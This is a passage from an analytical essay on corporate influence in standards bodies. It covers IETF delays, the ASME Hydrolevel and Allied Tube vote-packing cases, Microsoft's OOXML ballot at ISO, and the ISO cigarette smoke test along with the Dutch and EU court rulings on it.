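Here π(x, 0) is what the losing member gains from a common standard of quality x, and b is what the winner spends on a concession to that member, such as a cheap patent licence. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that spending that benefits the recipient. On the other side, V is the value of continuing to bargain, which β discounts because the benefit comes later.

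Suppose the standard is worth €4 million to the loser and further bargaining is worth €6 million. To get the loser to accept, the winner has to offer concessions worth €2 million to the loser. These cost the winner €2 million if they keep their full value when transferred (γ = 1). If half their value is lost (γ = 0.5), they cost €4 million, and the winner may prefer to keep bargaining. In the model, bargaining lasts too long only when winning brings private benefits and concessions cost the winner more than they are worth to the loser.

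Simcoe tested this on 2,601 proposals from 249 working groups. Each proposal had gone through at least one revision. Simcoe measured commercial conflict with a "suit-to-beard ratio", the percentage of email domains on a group's mailing list that belonged to .com or .net organisations during the year before a proposal first appeared. Simcoe treated a higher share as a sign that the technology was close to the market and that companies had more to gain from a particular design.

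Complicated technology might attract companies and also take longer to standardise. To separate the effect of complexity from that of companies fighting over a standard, Simcoe used the informational and experimental documents that IETF groups publish alongside their standards. These go through the same procedure but carry no official endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them. The main comparison covered 773 standards and 393 of the unendorsed documents.

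Relative to the other documents, each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. Estimates from other versions of the analysis ranged from 5.4 to 12.3 days. Participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies nearly eight months of extra deliberation. Standards took 774 days on average. The effect was largest for applications and data transport, where innovation was fastest and a standard was most likely to affect existing products.

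Delay also affected groups that companies did not control. In Simcoe's main analysis, the extra time standards took compared with other documents was about five months longer for proposals with an academic or non-profit author, but this difference became uncertain in comparisons within the same working group. University researchers usually have no patent portfolio to trade, and Simcoe suggests that academic and non-profit authors are less able or less willing to make concessions.

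These results show that commercial stakes slow agreement, but they are not evidence of capture. The ratio is based on counts of email domains, so it cannot be used to identify a company that stalls on purpose. Simcoe did not determine whether users gained or lost overall, and in the model some delay is worthwhile because it leaves time for a better design. More recent delays may also have other causes. Perkins (2024) reports that the median time to publish an IETF document rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2022, while page counts stayed roughly constant. Perkins gives growing technical complexity and the natural ageing of the system as possible reasons.

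### Moving the work to a friendlier body

If Halden expects to lose in one committee, it can look for another standards body with sympathetic members and a name that buyers will trust, and propose the work there. Or it can found a consortium with a few allies. Either way, it then presents the finished specification to the market.

In a model by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, a technology's sponsor picks the friendliest standards body whose approval will still persuade users. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) tested this idea on the rules of real bodies and found that those friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them. It also found that friendlier bodies tended to have better standards, which makes sense if a strong technology needs less outside scrutiny to win users over. A sponsor's move to a friendly body is therefore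 a reason to look more closely, but it does not show that the standard is poor.

Business groups have often created standards bodies themselves. Werle (2000), in *Institutional aspects of standardization*, describes dramatic growth in private consortia whose founders expected to do better there than in the established organisations. The IETF limits forum shopping among its working groups by requiring its steering group to approve each new one.

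Büthe and Mattli recount that in 1986 Japan's Consumer Product Safety Association adopted a ski standard at the request of the country's young ski industry. The committee had excluded foreign manufacturers from its meetings, and none of their skis met the standard. The justification was that Japanese snow was different. The association withdrew the standard after the United States and European governments began a trade dispute, but by then the sales season was effectively over.

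A company can also influence a standard in a regional body before it reaches an international one. Under the Vienna Agreement, a cooperation deal between ISO and CEN that Mattli and Büthe described in 2003, ISO led most joint projects. When CEN led, both organisations voted on its draft, and if both approved, it became an international standard without further technical discussion in ISO. A firm that had influenced the CEN committee would then have had less work to do in ISO.

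### Putting a patent into a standard

Besides getting their existing products approved, some companies seek standard-essential patents, which cover inventions that manufacturers have to use in order to follow a standard. To obtain one, Halden patents a smoke sensor, proposes a test or design that only this sensor can satisfy, and waits for the committee to adopt the proposal. Rival manufacturers that then build factories around the standard need a licence from Halden.

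Suppose an equally good sensor with no licence fee would have cost rivals €1 more per alarm to make. Before the committee decides, Halden can charge about €1 an alarm, because at a higher price everyone would choose the free design. Once the standard requires Halden's sensor, a rival that refuses to pay might lose €6 an alarm in redesign costs and missed sales. Halden can now charge almost €6, and the extra €5 comes from the committee's decision rather than the quality of the invention.

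Many standards bodies therefore ask participants to disclose relevant patents and to license them on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. If the committee hears about the patent early, it can still choose the free sensor. But people disagree about what is reasonable. Sidak (2016), in *Testing for Bias to Suppress Royalties for Standard-Essential Patents*, examines whether the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE)'s 2015 changes to its patent policy are biased against patent owners. Under the new policy, a reasonable royalty excludes any value that comes from the standard itself, which in the example is the €5. Patent owners also cannot seek an injunction against an unlicensed manufacturer until the appeals are over. Companies that pay royalties also have an interest in these rules and could capture a patent policy just as patent owners could.

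*Patents and the Performance of Voluntary Standard Setting Organizations* (Rysman and Simcoe, 2007) studies patents that owners had disclosed to standards bodies, and Simcoe's manuscript reports that citations to such patents rise after disclosure. *Competing on Standards* (Simcoe, Graham and Feldman) examines disclosures to 13 bodies and finds a relatively high rate of lawsuits. Small firms' patents led to lawsuits more often than those of large public companies, and the lawsuit rate for small firms' patents rose after disclosure. Small firms, as well as large incumbents, evidently have money at stake in patented standards.

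### When expertise deserves its weight

Defenders of industry-heavy committees can justify much of this influence. An engineer who has watched 200 test fires should have more say than a newcomer with a strong opinion. Drafting is tedious, and fewer people would volunteer if a late objection could undo their work without a technical reason. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, where members cannot directly observe the quality of a rival's design, even a long contest in which each side holds out can help select the better one. Sometimes the delay outweighs that gain, and an immediate random choice would be better.

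This defence depends on others being able to check the expertise. Halden's knowledge improves the standard if it publishes all 200 results and lets another laboratory repeat the tests, but if it shows only the 60 that suit its alarms, the group is relying on Halden's selection. The defence is also weak when seven affiliates repeat the same knowledge and it is counted seven times, or when a company outlasts its critics because it has a larger travel budget. Farrell and Simcoe find that a neutral outsider with the power to break deadlocks can improve on both a long contest and a random choice, even without knowing which design is better.

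Companies deserve credit for getting involved early only if others had a fair chance to do the same. In Büthe and Mattli's survey, more than 30% of American firms typically did not know about a new standard even at the enquiry stage. These firms had staff responsible for standards, so a tenants' association is unlikely to be better informed.

Some decisions also lie outside the engineers' expertise. They may be able to show that a more sensitive alarm detects a smouldering sofa four minutes sooner but causes three times as many false alarms. The people who will sleep near the alarm should decide whether the earlier warning is worth the disturbance, and Halden's laboratory work gives Halden no special authority to decide for them.

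## Three disputes over packed votes and biased interpretations

Vote packing and the misuse of committee offices are much harder to prove against a real company than to describe with an invented smoke-alarm maker. Two American lawsuits proved such conduct through letters, testimony and agreed facts that showed who had acted and why. Both concerned American bodies whose codes other countries also use. Microsoft's conduct in a later international dispute over its document format is more open to argument.

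### A letter about boilers

A heating boiler that runs low on water can explode. The boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) therefore required a device that shut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of a gauge glass. McDonnell & Miller, the leading maker of these devices, used a float. In 1965 a newcomer, Hydrolevel, began selling one with an electrical probe. Because boiling water surges and bubbles, Hydrolevel added a delay of 60 to 90 seconds to keep the probe from shutting off the fuel needlessly.

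In early 1971 a large customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, decided to switch to Hydrolevel. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Hydrolevel Corp. v. American Soc. of Mechanical Engineers, Inc* (1981) describes how McDonnell & Miller responded. The company's vice-president for research, John James, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. The chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive at Hartford, a boiler insurer. According to Hoke's *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), Hartford's owner bought McDonnell & Miller shortly afterwards.

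James and Hardin drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cut-off could include a time delay, and worded it to draw a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it. ASME's committee secretary, unaware that Hardin had helped to write the question, forwarded it to him for a reply, as the procedure required. The procedure also allowed a subcommittee chairman to answer alone if the reply was an "unofficial communication". Hardin wrote that a delay would leave "no positive assurance" against a dangerous fall in the water level. The answer went out on ASME letterhead 17 days after the question.

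The letter was misleading, because a device with a delay still stops the fuel in time if the installer mounts the probe high enough. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff nevertheless used the letter to suggest to customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code.

Hydrolevel learned of the letter in early 1972 and demanded a correction. In June ASME replied that a delay did not in itself violate the code, provided the fuel still stopped in time. James, by then the subcommittee's chairman, stayed out of its discussion but afterwards helped draft a critical part of the reply, according to *ASME vs. Hydrolevel Corp* (1995), a teaching case from Texas A&M University. Many customers still believed the original letter, and Hydrolevel went bankrupt before its lawsuit came to trial.

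The premise about seats, one of four behind a typical capture charge, fails here. McDonnell & Miller didn't need a majority on the subcommittee, because the procedure let one chairman decide alone. The other premises are unusually easy to support. The company gained by keeping out a device that the code allowed, Hardin's answer can be checked against the code, and the concealed authorship is strong evidence of intent. But this was a single episode that benefited one firm, and the text of the standard never changed. Carpenter and Moss reserve "capture" for consistent or repeated influence, so by their definition the case shows abuse of a committee office but not a captured ASME.

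### Why ASME had to pay

Hydrolevel sued under the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade. McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hartford for $75,000. ASME refused to settle. It had gained nothing from the letter, and its officials thought a society should not answer for volunteers who acted on their own behalf.

In 1982 the US Supreme Court ruled against ASME by six votes to three. It relied on the doctrine of apparent authority, under which an organisation is liable for an agent whose position leads outsiders to believe that the agent is acting for it. Customers cared about the letter because it came from ASME, not because of Hardin's private opinion of time delays. In the majority's words, ASME "cloaks its subcommittee officials with the authority of its reputation".

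ASME could have required someone else to check the letter, whereas a customer who received it could not tell how ASME had produced it. Liability gives a standards body a reason to make such checks, though it may seem harsh on a non-profit society that two volunteers had deceived.

The first jury put Hydrolevel's loss at $3.3 million. The trial judge subtracted the $800,000 in settlements and tripled the remaining $2.5 million, as antitrust law requires. The resulting award of $7.5 million was more than half of ASME's annual operating budget. The appeals court upheld ASME's liability but ordered a new trial on damages. The second jury arrived at $1.1 million, or $3.3 million after tripling, and the case ended with a payment of $4.75 million while legal fees were still in dispute.

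ASME then changed its procedures. It required at least five people to review each interpretation and published its replies to non-standard questions every month. It also added a notice of the right to appeal to its letterhead, and required staff and committee volunteers to sign a pledge to follow conflict-of-interest rules. Publication alone would have allowed Hydrolevel to challenge Hardin's 1971 answer within weeks. The changes also mattered outside the United States, because by 1984 the boiler code was law in all ten Canadian provinces as well as 46 US states.

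### Recruits for one meeting

Electrical wires in buildings often run through protective tubes called conduit. In 1980 the US National Electrical Code approved steel conduit but not a flexible plastic version sold by Carlon, a subsidiary of Indian Head. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body with about 31,500 members, publishes the Code and revises it every three years. In the lawsuit that followed, the Department of Justice and FTC filed the *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, which says that the Code is accepted worldwide.

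Carlon had asked the NFPA in 1978 to approve its product. An expert panel first rejected the proposal and then, in December 1979, accepted it. The members who attended the annual meeting made the final decision on the panel's text. A simple majority was enough, and anyone who had belonged for 30 days could vote.

Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to fill the meeting with voters. At the oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988), Allied's own lawyer said that Allied had gathered 155 voters, including executives, sales agents and the wife of a sales director, and that the steel companies together had 230. Casebriefs' *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc* puts the cost of the voters' membership and attendance at more than $100,000.

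Carlon's proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies' 230 recruits made up 29% of those voting. If they all voted as the companies wished, everyone else favoured plastic by 390 to 164, and five fewer recruits would have reversed the result.

Carlon appealed to the NFPA's board, which found that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not broken them. Carlon then sued. The jury found that the packing had "subverted" the NFPA's consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade. It set damages at $3.8 million before tripling.

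### When obeying the rules is no defence

The trial judge threw out the verdict under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, which protects people who jointly petition a government, even if they want to hurt a competitor. The doctrine is partly named after a case in which railroads ran a deceptive publicity campaign to win laws against truckers. The Supreme Court held that this was political activity, which the Sherman Act did not cover.

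Allied's lawyer argued that packing the NFPA meeting deserved the same protection. Twenty-six states had adopted the Code word for word and 19 had adopted it with amendments, so he said influencing the Code was the most practical way to influence the law. He said packing a meeting might be inelegant, as democratic politics often is.

The appeals court restored the verdict, and the U.S. Supreme Court (1988) agreed by seven votes to two. The NFPA had no official authority, and its members included businesses with an economic incentive to restrict competition. It could not be treated as a legislature just because legislatures routinely adopted its Code. Allied also could not rely on its literal compliance with the rules. The Court reasoned that competitors may write standards together because the results can benefit everyone, and that this benefit depends on safeguards against bias by interested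 members. An association cannot make anticompetitive conduct lawful by adopting rules that omit those safeguards.

The Court denied immunity at least where a company with an economic interest takes part in a private association's decision, which is narrower than a ban on packed meetings. The ruling covers harm that the standard causes by its own force in the market, such as when a contractor avoids plastic because insurers and inspectors follow the Code. The Court did not decide whether a company must also pay for sales a rival lost through laws that adopted the Code. The Department of Justice and FTC said that a company could generally present accurate technical evidence about the dangers of a rival's product without breaking antitrust law, so Allied could have sent an engineer with fire data instead of 155 voters.

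Both lower courts accepted that some scientific findings pointed to a fire hazard, and the NFPA's directors still had doubts about safety when they refused Carlon an interim approval. The Code allowed the plastic conduit in 1984, but only in buildings of up to three storeys. The jury also found that Carlon had received a full appeal and that the meeting had not effectively settled the matter, although the vote was a substantial factor. So although the companies' intent and influence are well established, the public's loss is uncertain. The main loss may have been that builders of low-rise housing had one less product to choose from for a few years.

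Antitrust law has since become an argument for stricter supervision inside standards bodies. *NEC Survives ANSI Appeal*, a trade-press report in EC&M on a later dispute over the Code, records a conclusion that a successful challenge would have left the NFPA unable to police its standards work "as the antitrust laws require".

### Office Open XML takes the fast track

In the 2000s Microsoft developed Office Open XML, a file format for word-processing documents, presentations and spreadsheets. It took the specification to Ecma International, an industry association, which published it as an Ecma standard after other companies had contributed. In December 2006 Ecma submitted the standard to JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology.

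Ecma's liaison status with JTC 1 gave it access to the "fast-track" procedure. As ISO (2008) explains, a specification written elsewhere in the industry can enter this procedure directly as a draft international standard, skipping the earlier drafting stages. National bodies receive a finished text, send comments and vote. If the draft fails, it can be amended at a meeting, after which national bodies have 30 days to change their votes.

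Microsoft and its supporters had a reasonable case for a standard. One stated aim was to preserve two decades of documents whose original programs were becoming incompatible with newer technology. Supporters argued that the existing ISO format, OpenDocument, could not reproduce every feature of those files, and that a published specification would let other companies write software to read them. ISO approval could also help Microsoft win government contracts.

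Opponents replied that a second standard for the same job would defeat the purpose of having a standard. The anonymous *DIS 29500 “Office Open XML” Fact Sheet* (2007) urged national bodies to vote no for this reason, and asked them not to abstain. Other critics complained that the text, at about 6,000 pages, was too long to review properly in a five-month ballot. Some opponents, including IBM, had products that supported OpenDocument, so both camps had commercial interests.

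The US government's standards institute, NIST, took a position between the two. It believed the government should remain neutral unless someone found a substantive technical problem that could not be resolved (NIST, 2007). It expected negotiations over the comments to shape the final text, as they had for OpenDocument.

### The arithmetic of the two ballots

The first ballot closed on 2 September 2007, and the draft failed both of the usual tests for approval. Microsoft's *Voting on DIS 29500* reproduced ISO's announcement, which gave the result in percentages. The table adds the vote counts.

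| Test | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes of JTC 1's participating members in favour (at least two-thirds) | 17 of 32 (53%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |
| Negative votes among all national bodies (no more than a quarter) | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |
| Result | Failed | Approved |

JTC 1 had 41 participating members, but nine abstained in each ballot and so did not count. Two-thirds of the remaining 32 is 21.3, so the draft needed 22 favourable votes and was five short. It came much closer on the second test. If one country had abstained instead of voting no, 17 of 68 votes would have been negative, exactly a quarter.

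The first ballot produced 3,500 comments, which officials merged into just over 1,000 separate issues. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to resolve them. Eight-hour days would have left less than two and a half minutes for each issue. Delegates discussed the issues that countries had marked as priorities, such as accessibility and date formats, and dealt with the rest by vote. ISO says the participants agreed to this method.

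The digital-rights group EDRi had thought consensus unlikely. Its *OOXML* (2007) mentioned that the standards bodies of New Zealand and France had suggested publishing the specification as a technical report instead and allowing more time to work on it. But enough countries changed their votes by 29 March for the draft to pass. The margin was small. If three of the 24 participating members in favour had voted no, support would have fallen to 21 of 32, just under two-thirds.

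### Late members and the Swedish vote

Critics suspected that Microsoft's allies had packed the vote by bringing new countries into JTC 1 and new companies into national committees.

JTC 1's participating membership grew from 30 to 41 before the first ballot closed. In a mailing-list post, *ooXML*, Leenaars (2007) counted 14 negative votes among the original 30. Participating members cast 15 negative votes in all, so if Leenaars's unofficial count is right, only one of the 11 newcomers opposed the draft. Such lopsided support is a good reason to ask who encouraged them to join, but it does not show that anyone did, since a country might join because it wanted a full vote on an important format.

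The newcomers did not decide the outcome either. The draft failed in 2007 despite their support. It passed in 2008, and would have failed without them only if at least nine had voted yes and none had voted no, but two of them, Ecuador and Venezuela, voted no.

The evidence of recruitment into a national committee is firmer in Sweden's case. In August 2007 about 20 companies, many of them Microsoft business partners, joined the Swedish Standards Institute's committee shortly before it voted to back the draft. A Microsoft employee had sent partners a message offering marketing support if they joined and voted yes. Microsoft acknowledged the message but said that the employee had acted against company policy and that it had withdrawn the offer.

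The institute annulled the vote because one participant had broken its rules by voting more than once, not because of the late arrivals. There was no time for another vote, so Sweden abstained. A yes vote from Sweden would have raised support among participating members to 18 of 33 and left 18 of 70 votes negative, so the draft would still have failed both tests.

The Swedish episode resembles Allied Tube's recruitment, but the evidence shows only that one employee offered an inducement and that partners arrived in time to vote. It does not establish that Microsoft's management planned this or that the same thing happened in the countries that later changed their votes. Those countries may have found that the Geneva amendments answered their objections, as ISO's account suggests. It is also doubtful that the public lost by having a second document standard, because people with old Office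 files gained a published description of the format.

### Appeals and changes to the rules

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval. They complained, among other things, about the handling of the Geneva meeting, where most issues were not discussed individually. ISO announced in 2008 that the appeals had not won enough support from the technical boards of ISO and IEC to go further, which allowed the standard to be published. A country that lost such an appeal could not take its case to a jury, and the boards that rejected the appeal belonged to the organisations whose procedure it challenged.

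The Swedish institute changed its rules so that a new member had to take part in a committee's work before it could vote. This deals with recruits who appear for a single ballot, although a company that plans ahead can still have its partners join early. JTC 1 gave up its separate rulebook in 2010 and moved to the general ISO/IEC Directives with a supplement. After that, a fast-track draft that had changed since the first ballot went to another full vote, whereas countries had previously only revised their earlier votes. ISO and IEC kept the two voting tests, neither of which depends on when a country joined the committee or who sat on its mirror committee.

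## The ISO cigarette test and its legal consequences

Any harm to the public is easier to judge for the ISO cigarette test than for ISO's approval of a second document format, because a laboratory can test the same brand by two methods and compare the readings. EU law limits the smoke from one cigarette to 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide, and it names the ISO standards for measuring them. Tobacco company scientists did much of the work behind those standards.

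### How a machine smokes a cigarette

A technician fixes a cigarette in a holder and lights it. A pump then draws puffs of a set size at set intervals until the cigarette has burned down to a marked length. The smoke passes through a fibre pad that traps the particles. The laboratory weighs the pad, subtracts the weight of the water and nicotine, and counts the rest as tar. Carbon monoxide is a gas, so it passes through the pad and the laboratory measures it separately.

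Many filters have tiny ventilation holes. When the machine draws on the cigarette, fresh air comes in through the holes and dilutes the smoke, which lowers all three readings. But the holes often sit where a smoker holds the cigarette, so lips and fingers block them, according to *What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?* (2023), a report from RIVM, the Dutch public-health institute.

The ISO test leaves the filter's ventilation holes open. *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products* (Ji and Jin, 2022) gives the test's settings as a two-second, 35 ml puff every 60 seconds. The main alternative, the "intense" regime, blocks all the holes and takes a two-second, 55 ml puff every 30 seconds. The smoking machine therefore draws 35 ml a minute in the ISO test and 110 ml in the intense one, or 3.1 times as much.

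That ratio understates the change for a ventilated cigarette, because part of each ISO puff is fresh air that never touched the tobacco. If a fraction v of the puff enters through the holes, the volume drawn through the tobacco each minute is

puff volume × puffs per minute × (1 − v)

In the intense test v is zero. The table compares three invented cigarettes.

| Share of each ISO puff that enters through the holes | Through the tobacco, ISO | Through the tobacco, intense | Ratio |
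|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 ml a minute | 110 ml a minute | 3.1 |
| Half | 17.5 ml | 110 ml | 6.3 |
| Four-fifths | 7 ml | 110 ml | 15.7 |

Yields do not follow these ratios exactly, because the legal limits apply per cigarette and a cigarette smoked harder burns out sooner. Suppose a cigarette without ventilation holes lasts eight minutes and takes eight puffs in the ISO test, but lasts five minutes and takes ten puffs in the intense one. The machine draws 280 ml through it in the ISO test and 550 ml in the intense test, about twice as much rather than three times. Faster puffs also change how the tobacco burns and how much the filter catches.

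Ji and Jin found that the effect can vary widely between cigarettes. They tested three reference cigarettes under both regimes and measured carcinogens called aromatic amines. The yield of one amine, o-toluidine, rose about 1.7-fold in two of the cigarettes but 4.1-fold in the third, which had very low tar. The machine drew the same volume per minute from all three, so the difference came from the cigarettes.

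### RIVM's measurements

In 2018 RIVM tested 100 brands on the Dutch market with the Canadian version of the intense method. Compared with the levels manufacturers had declared from ISO tests, it found 2 to 26 times as much tar, 2 to 17 times as much nicotine and 2 to 20 times as much carbon monoxide.

The Dutch product-safety regulator, the NVWA, then commissioned a second study using the World Health Organization's (WHO) version of the test. For the 2023 report, RIVM tested 20 cigarettes of every filter brand sold in the country and compared the averages with the companies' ISO figures in an EU database. Tar was 1.7 to 17 times higher, nicotine 1.2 to 11 times and carbon monoxide 2 to 15 times. Even after RIVM allowed for measurement error, every brand exceeded the legal limits for tar and carbon monoxide, and only three met the limit for nicotine.

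| Brand (mg per cigarette, ISO → WHO Intense) | Tar | Nicotine | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauloises Brunes | 10 → 17 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 6 → 12 |
| Marlboro Red | 10 → 28 | 0.7 → 1.9 | 10 → 26 |
| Marlboro Prime | 1 → 17 | 0.1 → 1.0 | 2 → 22 |
| Karelia S crème | 3 → 30 | 0.4 → 2.8 | 2 → 30 |

Gauloises Brunes yields ten times as much tar as Marlboro Prime under the ISO test, but the same amount under the intense test. Karelia S crème looks much milder than Marlboro Red on the ISO figures and slightly stronger on the intense ones. The choice of method therefore affects how the brands rank as well as their measured yields.

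Neither regime shows what a particular person inhales, because people puff differently and some leave a few ventilation holes uncovered. RIVM also compared its own laboratory's results with figures from companies, but differences between laboratories are far too small to explain a gap as wide as 1 mg against 17 mg. RIVM recommends writing the WHO method into the law because it comes closer to real smoking.

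### From CORESTA to ISO

ISO/TC 126, the committee responsible for the test, was founded in 1968. Much of its science came from CORESTA, a research organisation that industry chemists had set up in 1955. Tobacco companies' internal documents, which became public when the companies settled lawsuits in the United States, describe how the committee and CORESTA worked together. For a 2001 article in the journal Tobacco Control, Bialous and Yach searched these documents for terms such as "ISO", "CORESTA" and "tar and nicotine deliveries", and for the names of key people.

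The papers show a regular route for a new test method:

1. CORESTA's scientists develop the method and try it out in several laboratories.
2. CORESTA publishes it as a recommended method.
3. CORESTA submits it to ISO/TC 126, directly or through a national body such as the British or American one.
4. The national bodies vote on it. If the committee wants more research first, it almost always asks CORESTA.

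According to CORESTA minutes, a 1997 draft standard for measuring nicotine in the air was technically the same as CORESTA's own method, and ISO was to publish it with only editorial changes.

In a 1993 letter, a Philip Morris researcher estimated that CORESTA was entirely under the industry's control and that about 80% of ISO/TC 126 came from industry. He wrote that the best approach was to "do all the technical work within CORESTA and then have it endorsed by ISO". At the committee's 1995 meeting, only seven of the 52 people present identified themselves as representing a national standards body. The chairman had worked for Imperial Tobacco and was known as the inventor of a type of ventilated filter.

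Outsiders had some effect. In 1996 the British national body submitted its own proposals, and government laboratories wanted a say. CORESTA decided to hold back its revised methods until it knew what ISO would change. But for tests of hand-rolled cigarettes, it proposed inviting government laboratories only after its own scientists had settled the method.

In the early 1980s British American Tobacco (BAT) sold a cigarette called Barclay, whose filter let in air through channels along its sides. BAT advertised 1 mg of tar, but the cigarette yielded 5 mg when the channels were blocked. Philip Morris objected that the standard test did not suit this design. BAT replied, correctly, that people got more tar than the test machine did from every ventilated cigarette, including Philip Morris's. The companies fought over this at ISO meetings from 1985 to 1988. In 1989 they agreed that CORESTA would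 develop a new test for channelled filters and leave measurements of conventional ones unchanged, so both companies kept the low readings they relied on for their conventional ventilated cigarettes.

The other episode concerned a coming European limit of 15 mg of tar. A Philip Morris executive wrote in a 1993 memo that the company had expected the limit since 1988 and had put together a team from 23 markets to harmonise the test methods. The new ISO method lowered the reading for a European Marlboro from about 15.5 mg to 14.5 mg, although he wrote that "no product change ever took place".

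### The case for a test that only compares

The fullest defence of the method came from the industry's side, in Baker's *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology* (2014). Baker first submitted the paper, a reply to Bialous and Yach, in September 2001, soon after their article appeared. Baker accuses them of building their case on a few selective quotations, and makes two points that deserve weight.

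The US Federal Trade Commission, a government agency, specified the first standard smoking-machine test in 1966. CORESTA's 1969 method was similar in many respects. National versions later differed in details such as butt length, which changed tar readings by about 10%, and ISO brought them together in a common method in 1991. The one-milligram fall in the Marlboro reading was about 6%, well within that range. Harmonisation was therefore a reasonable technical project, even though Philip Morris also saw it as a way to meet a limit without changing its product.

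Baker also argues that the test was meant to compare cigarettes smoked under identical conditions and was never expected to predict what people inhale, since no two people smoke alike. The Federal Trade Commission said so in 1967. Health authorities then used the readings to set limits, and companies responded with lower-tar products. Baker reads the evidence as showing that smokers who switch to these products make up for only part of the reduction in tar.

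Bialous and Yach agreed that the test could rank cigarettes but not measure a smoker's intake. This shifts some of the blame to legislators, who based a health limit on a comparison test. But RIVM's results weaken this defence, because a ranking helps smokers only if it roughly holds when they smoke. The ranking of Karelia S crème and Marlboro Red did not hold under the regime that blocks the filter's ventilation holes. A company that advertised a 1 mg cigarette also encouraged customers to treat the number as more than a laboratory comparison.

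### How much of a capture case this makes

A typical capture charge rests on four premises. The documents support the premise about seats for the 1990s, but only with an employee's estimate and one attendance list, not a count of the national committees. They support the premise about influence more strongly, because CORESTA wrote the drafts and also did the research that might have challenged them. The interests of companies and smokers also diverged. Companies could market cigarettes with low readings to worried smokers, who then covered the filter's ventilation holes and inhaled more than the readings suggested.

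Whether the standard fell short of the public interest depends on the benchmark. One definite benchmark is the EU's 2014 tobacco directive, which defines emissions as substances released when a product is used as intended. The ISO test does badly by that measure. But lawmakers wrote this definition long after the 1991 method and prescribed that method in the same directive, so the committee is not solely to blame for the method's use.

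There is good evidence that the companies acted deliberately in the 1991 change to the method, but much less for the open holes, which account for a far bigger gap. A company memo ties the 1991 method to a plan for meeting the tar limit, although that plan saved only about a milligram. The basic method came from an American agency, and the published extracts do not show the committee rejecting a proposal to block the holes in ordinary cigarettes. The Barclay settlement is the closest evidence that companies kept the flaw on purpose. On Carpenter and Moss's test, there is a good case for corrosive capture in how the industry maintained and adjusted the method, but not in its original design.

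### The Dutch lawsuit and the first ruling

In the summer of 2018 the Dutch Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation, supported by medical associations, a hospital and others, used RIVM's first study as evidence in asking the NVWA to take filter cigarettes that exceeded the limits off the market. The NVWA refused because the directive allowed only the ISO method, under which the cigarettes met the limits, according to the judgment of the district court that heard the case (Rechtbank Rotterdam, 2022).

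The Rotterdam court asked the CJEU whether that part of the directive was valid. One of its questions came close to alleging capture, because the WHO's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's interests, and the industry had helped to write the standards. The directive bars laboratories under the industry's control from verifying the measurements, so its reliance on ISO/TC 126 looks odd.

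The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on case C-160/20 on 22 February 2022. *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the Court's press release, explains that the treaty does not forbid all participation by the industry, and that the "mere fact" that tobacco companies had taken part at ISO could not make the provision invalid. The Court ruled only on participation and did not examine how the committee had reached its text. It also refused to judge the directive by the scientific studies that the Rotterdam court had cited, because all of them appeared after the EU adopted the directive in April 2014. Researchers had known about blocked holes for decades by then, but this did not help the foundation's case.

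The Court also held, in the foundation's favour, that the ISO standards did not bind the general public, because the EU had never published them in its Official Journal. They did bind companies, which could obtain them through national bodies. If the standards did not bind the foundation, the national court had to look for a method suited to cigarettes "consumed as intended". According to Tobacco Reporter's *Ruling Could Impact EU Smoke-Deliveries Measurement* (2022), the foundation's lawyer said that the Court had effectively thrown out the ISO method. In November the Rotterdam court agreed with the foundation and ordered the NVWA to act.

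### Free access, but no other method

The NVWA, the health ministry and the tobacco manufacturers appealed. The Dutch appeals tribunal for trade and industry then asked the CJEU the narrower question of whether the foundation could still demand another method when it had read the standards in the library of the Dutch national body.

On 21 April 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-155/24 that people who have had access to the official text of the standards cannot use its absence from the Official Journal as a reason to demand other measurements (*Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 21 April 2026*, 2026). The Court added that access to such standards must be general, effective, free of charge and non-discriminatory. The EU must pay for that access, according to the Court's accompanying press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026).

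The ruling extends the concern for public access in *Public.Resource.Org* to international standards that an EU law makes mandatory. CEN and CENELEC (2026) again stressed that the Court had not affected copyright. Greater access did not help the foundation, whose legal argument had depended on the standards being hard to obtain. Once the EU provides free access, no one will be able to use that argument, and citizens will still have to accept the results of the smoking-machine test even though they can read its method.

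The Dutch tribunal annulled the Rotterdam judgment later in 2026. That decision is final, as Blik op Nieuws reported in *NVWA hoeft toch niet handhavend op te treden tegen verkoop filtersigaretten*. Both courts decided who may change the ISO test, and neither found that it reflects real smoking.

### Why the method was so hard to replace

The intense regime was available as a better test. Members of an ISO/TC 126 working group agreed in April 2010 to compare it with the ordinary regime on ten types of cigarette, and ISO published a technical report on the work (ISO, 2014). ISO issued standards for the intense regime in 2018, but they did not affect the legal test because the EU's 2014 directive listed the older standards by number. The published record does not show whether the eight years between the working group's decision and the new standards were due to ordinary committee delay or something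 worse.

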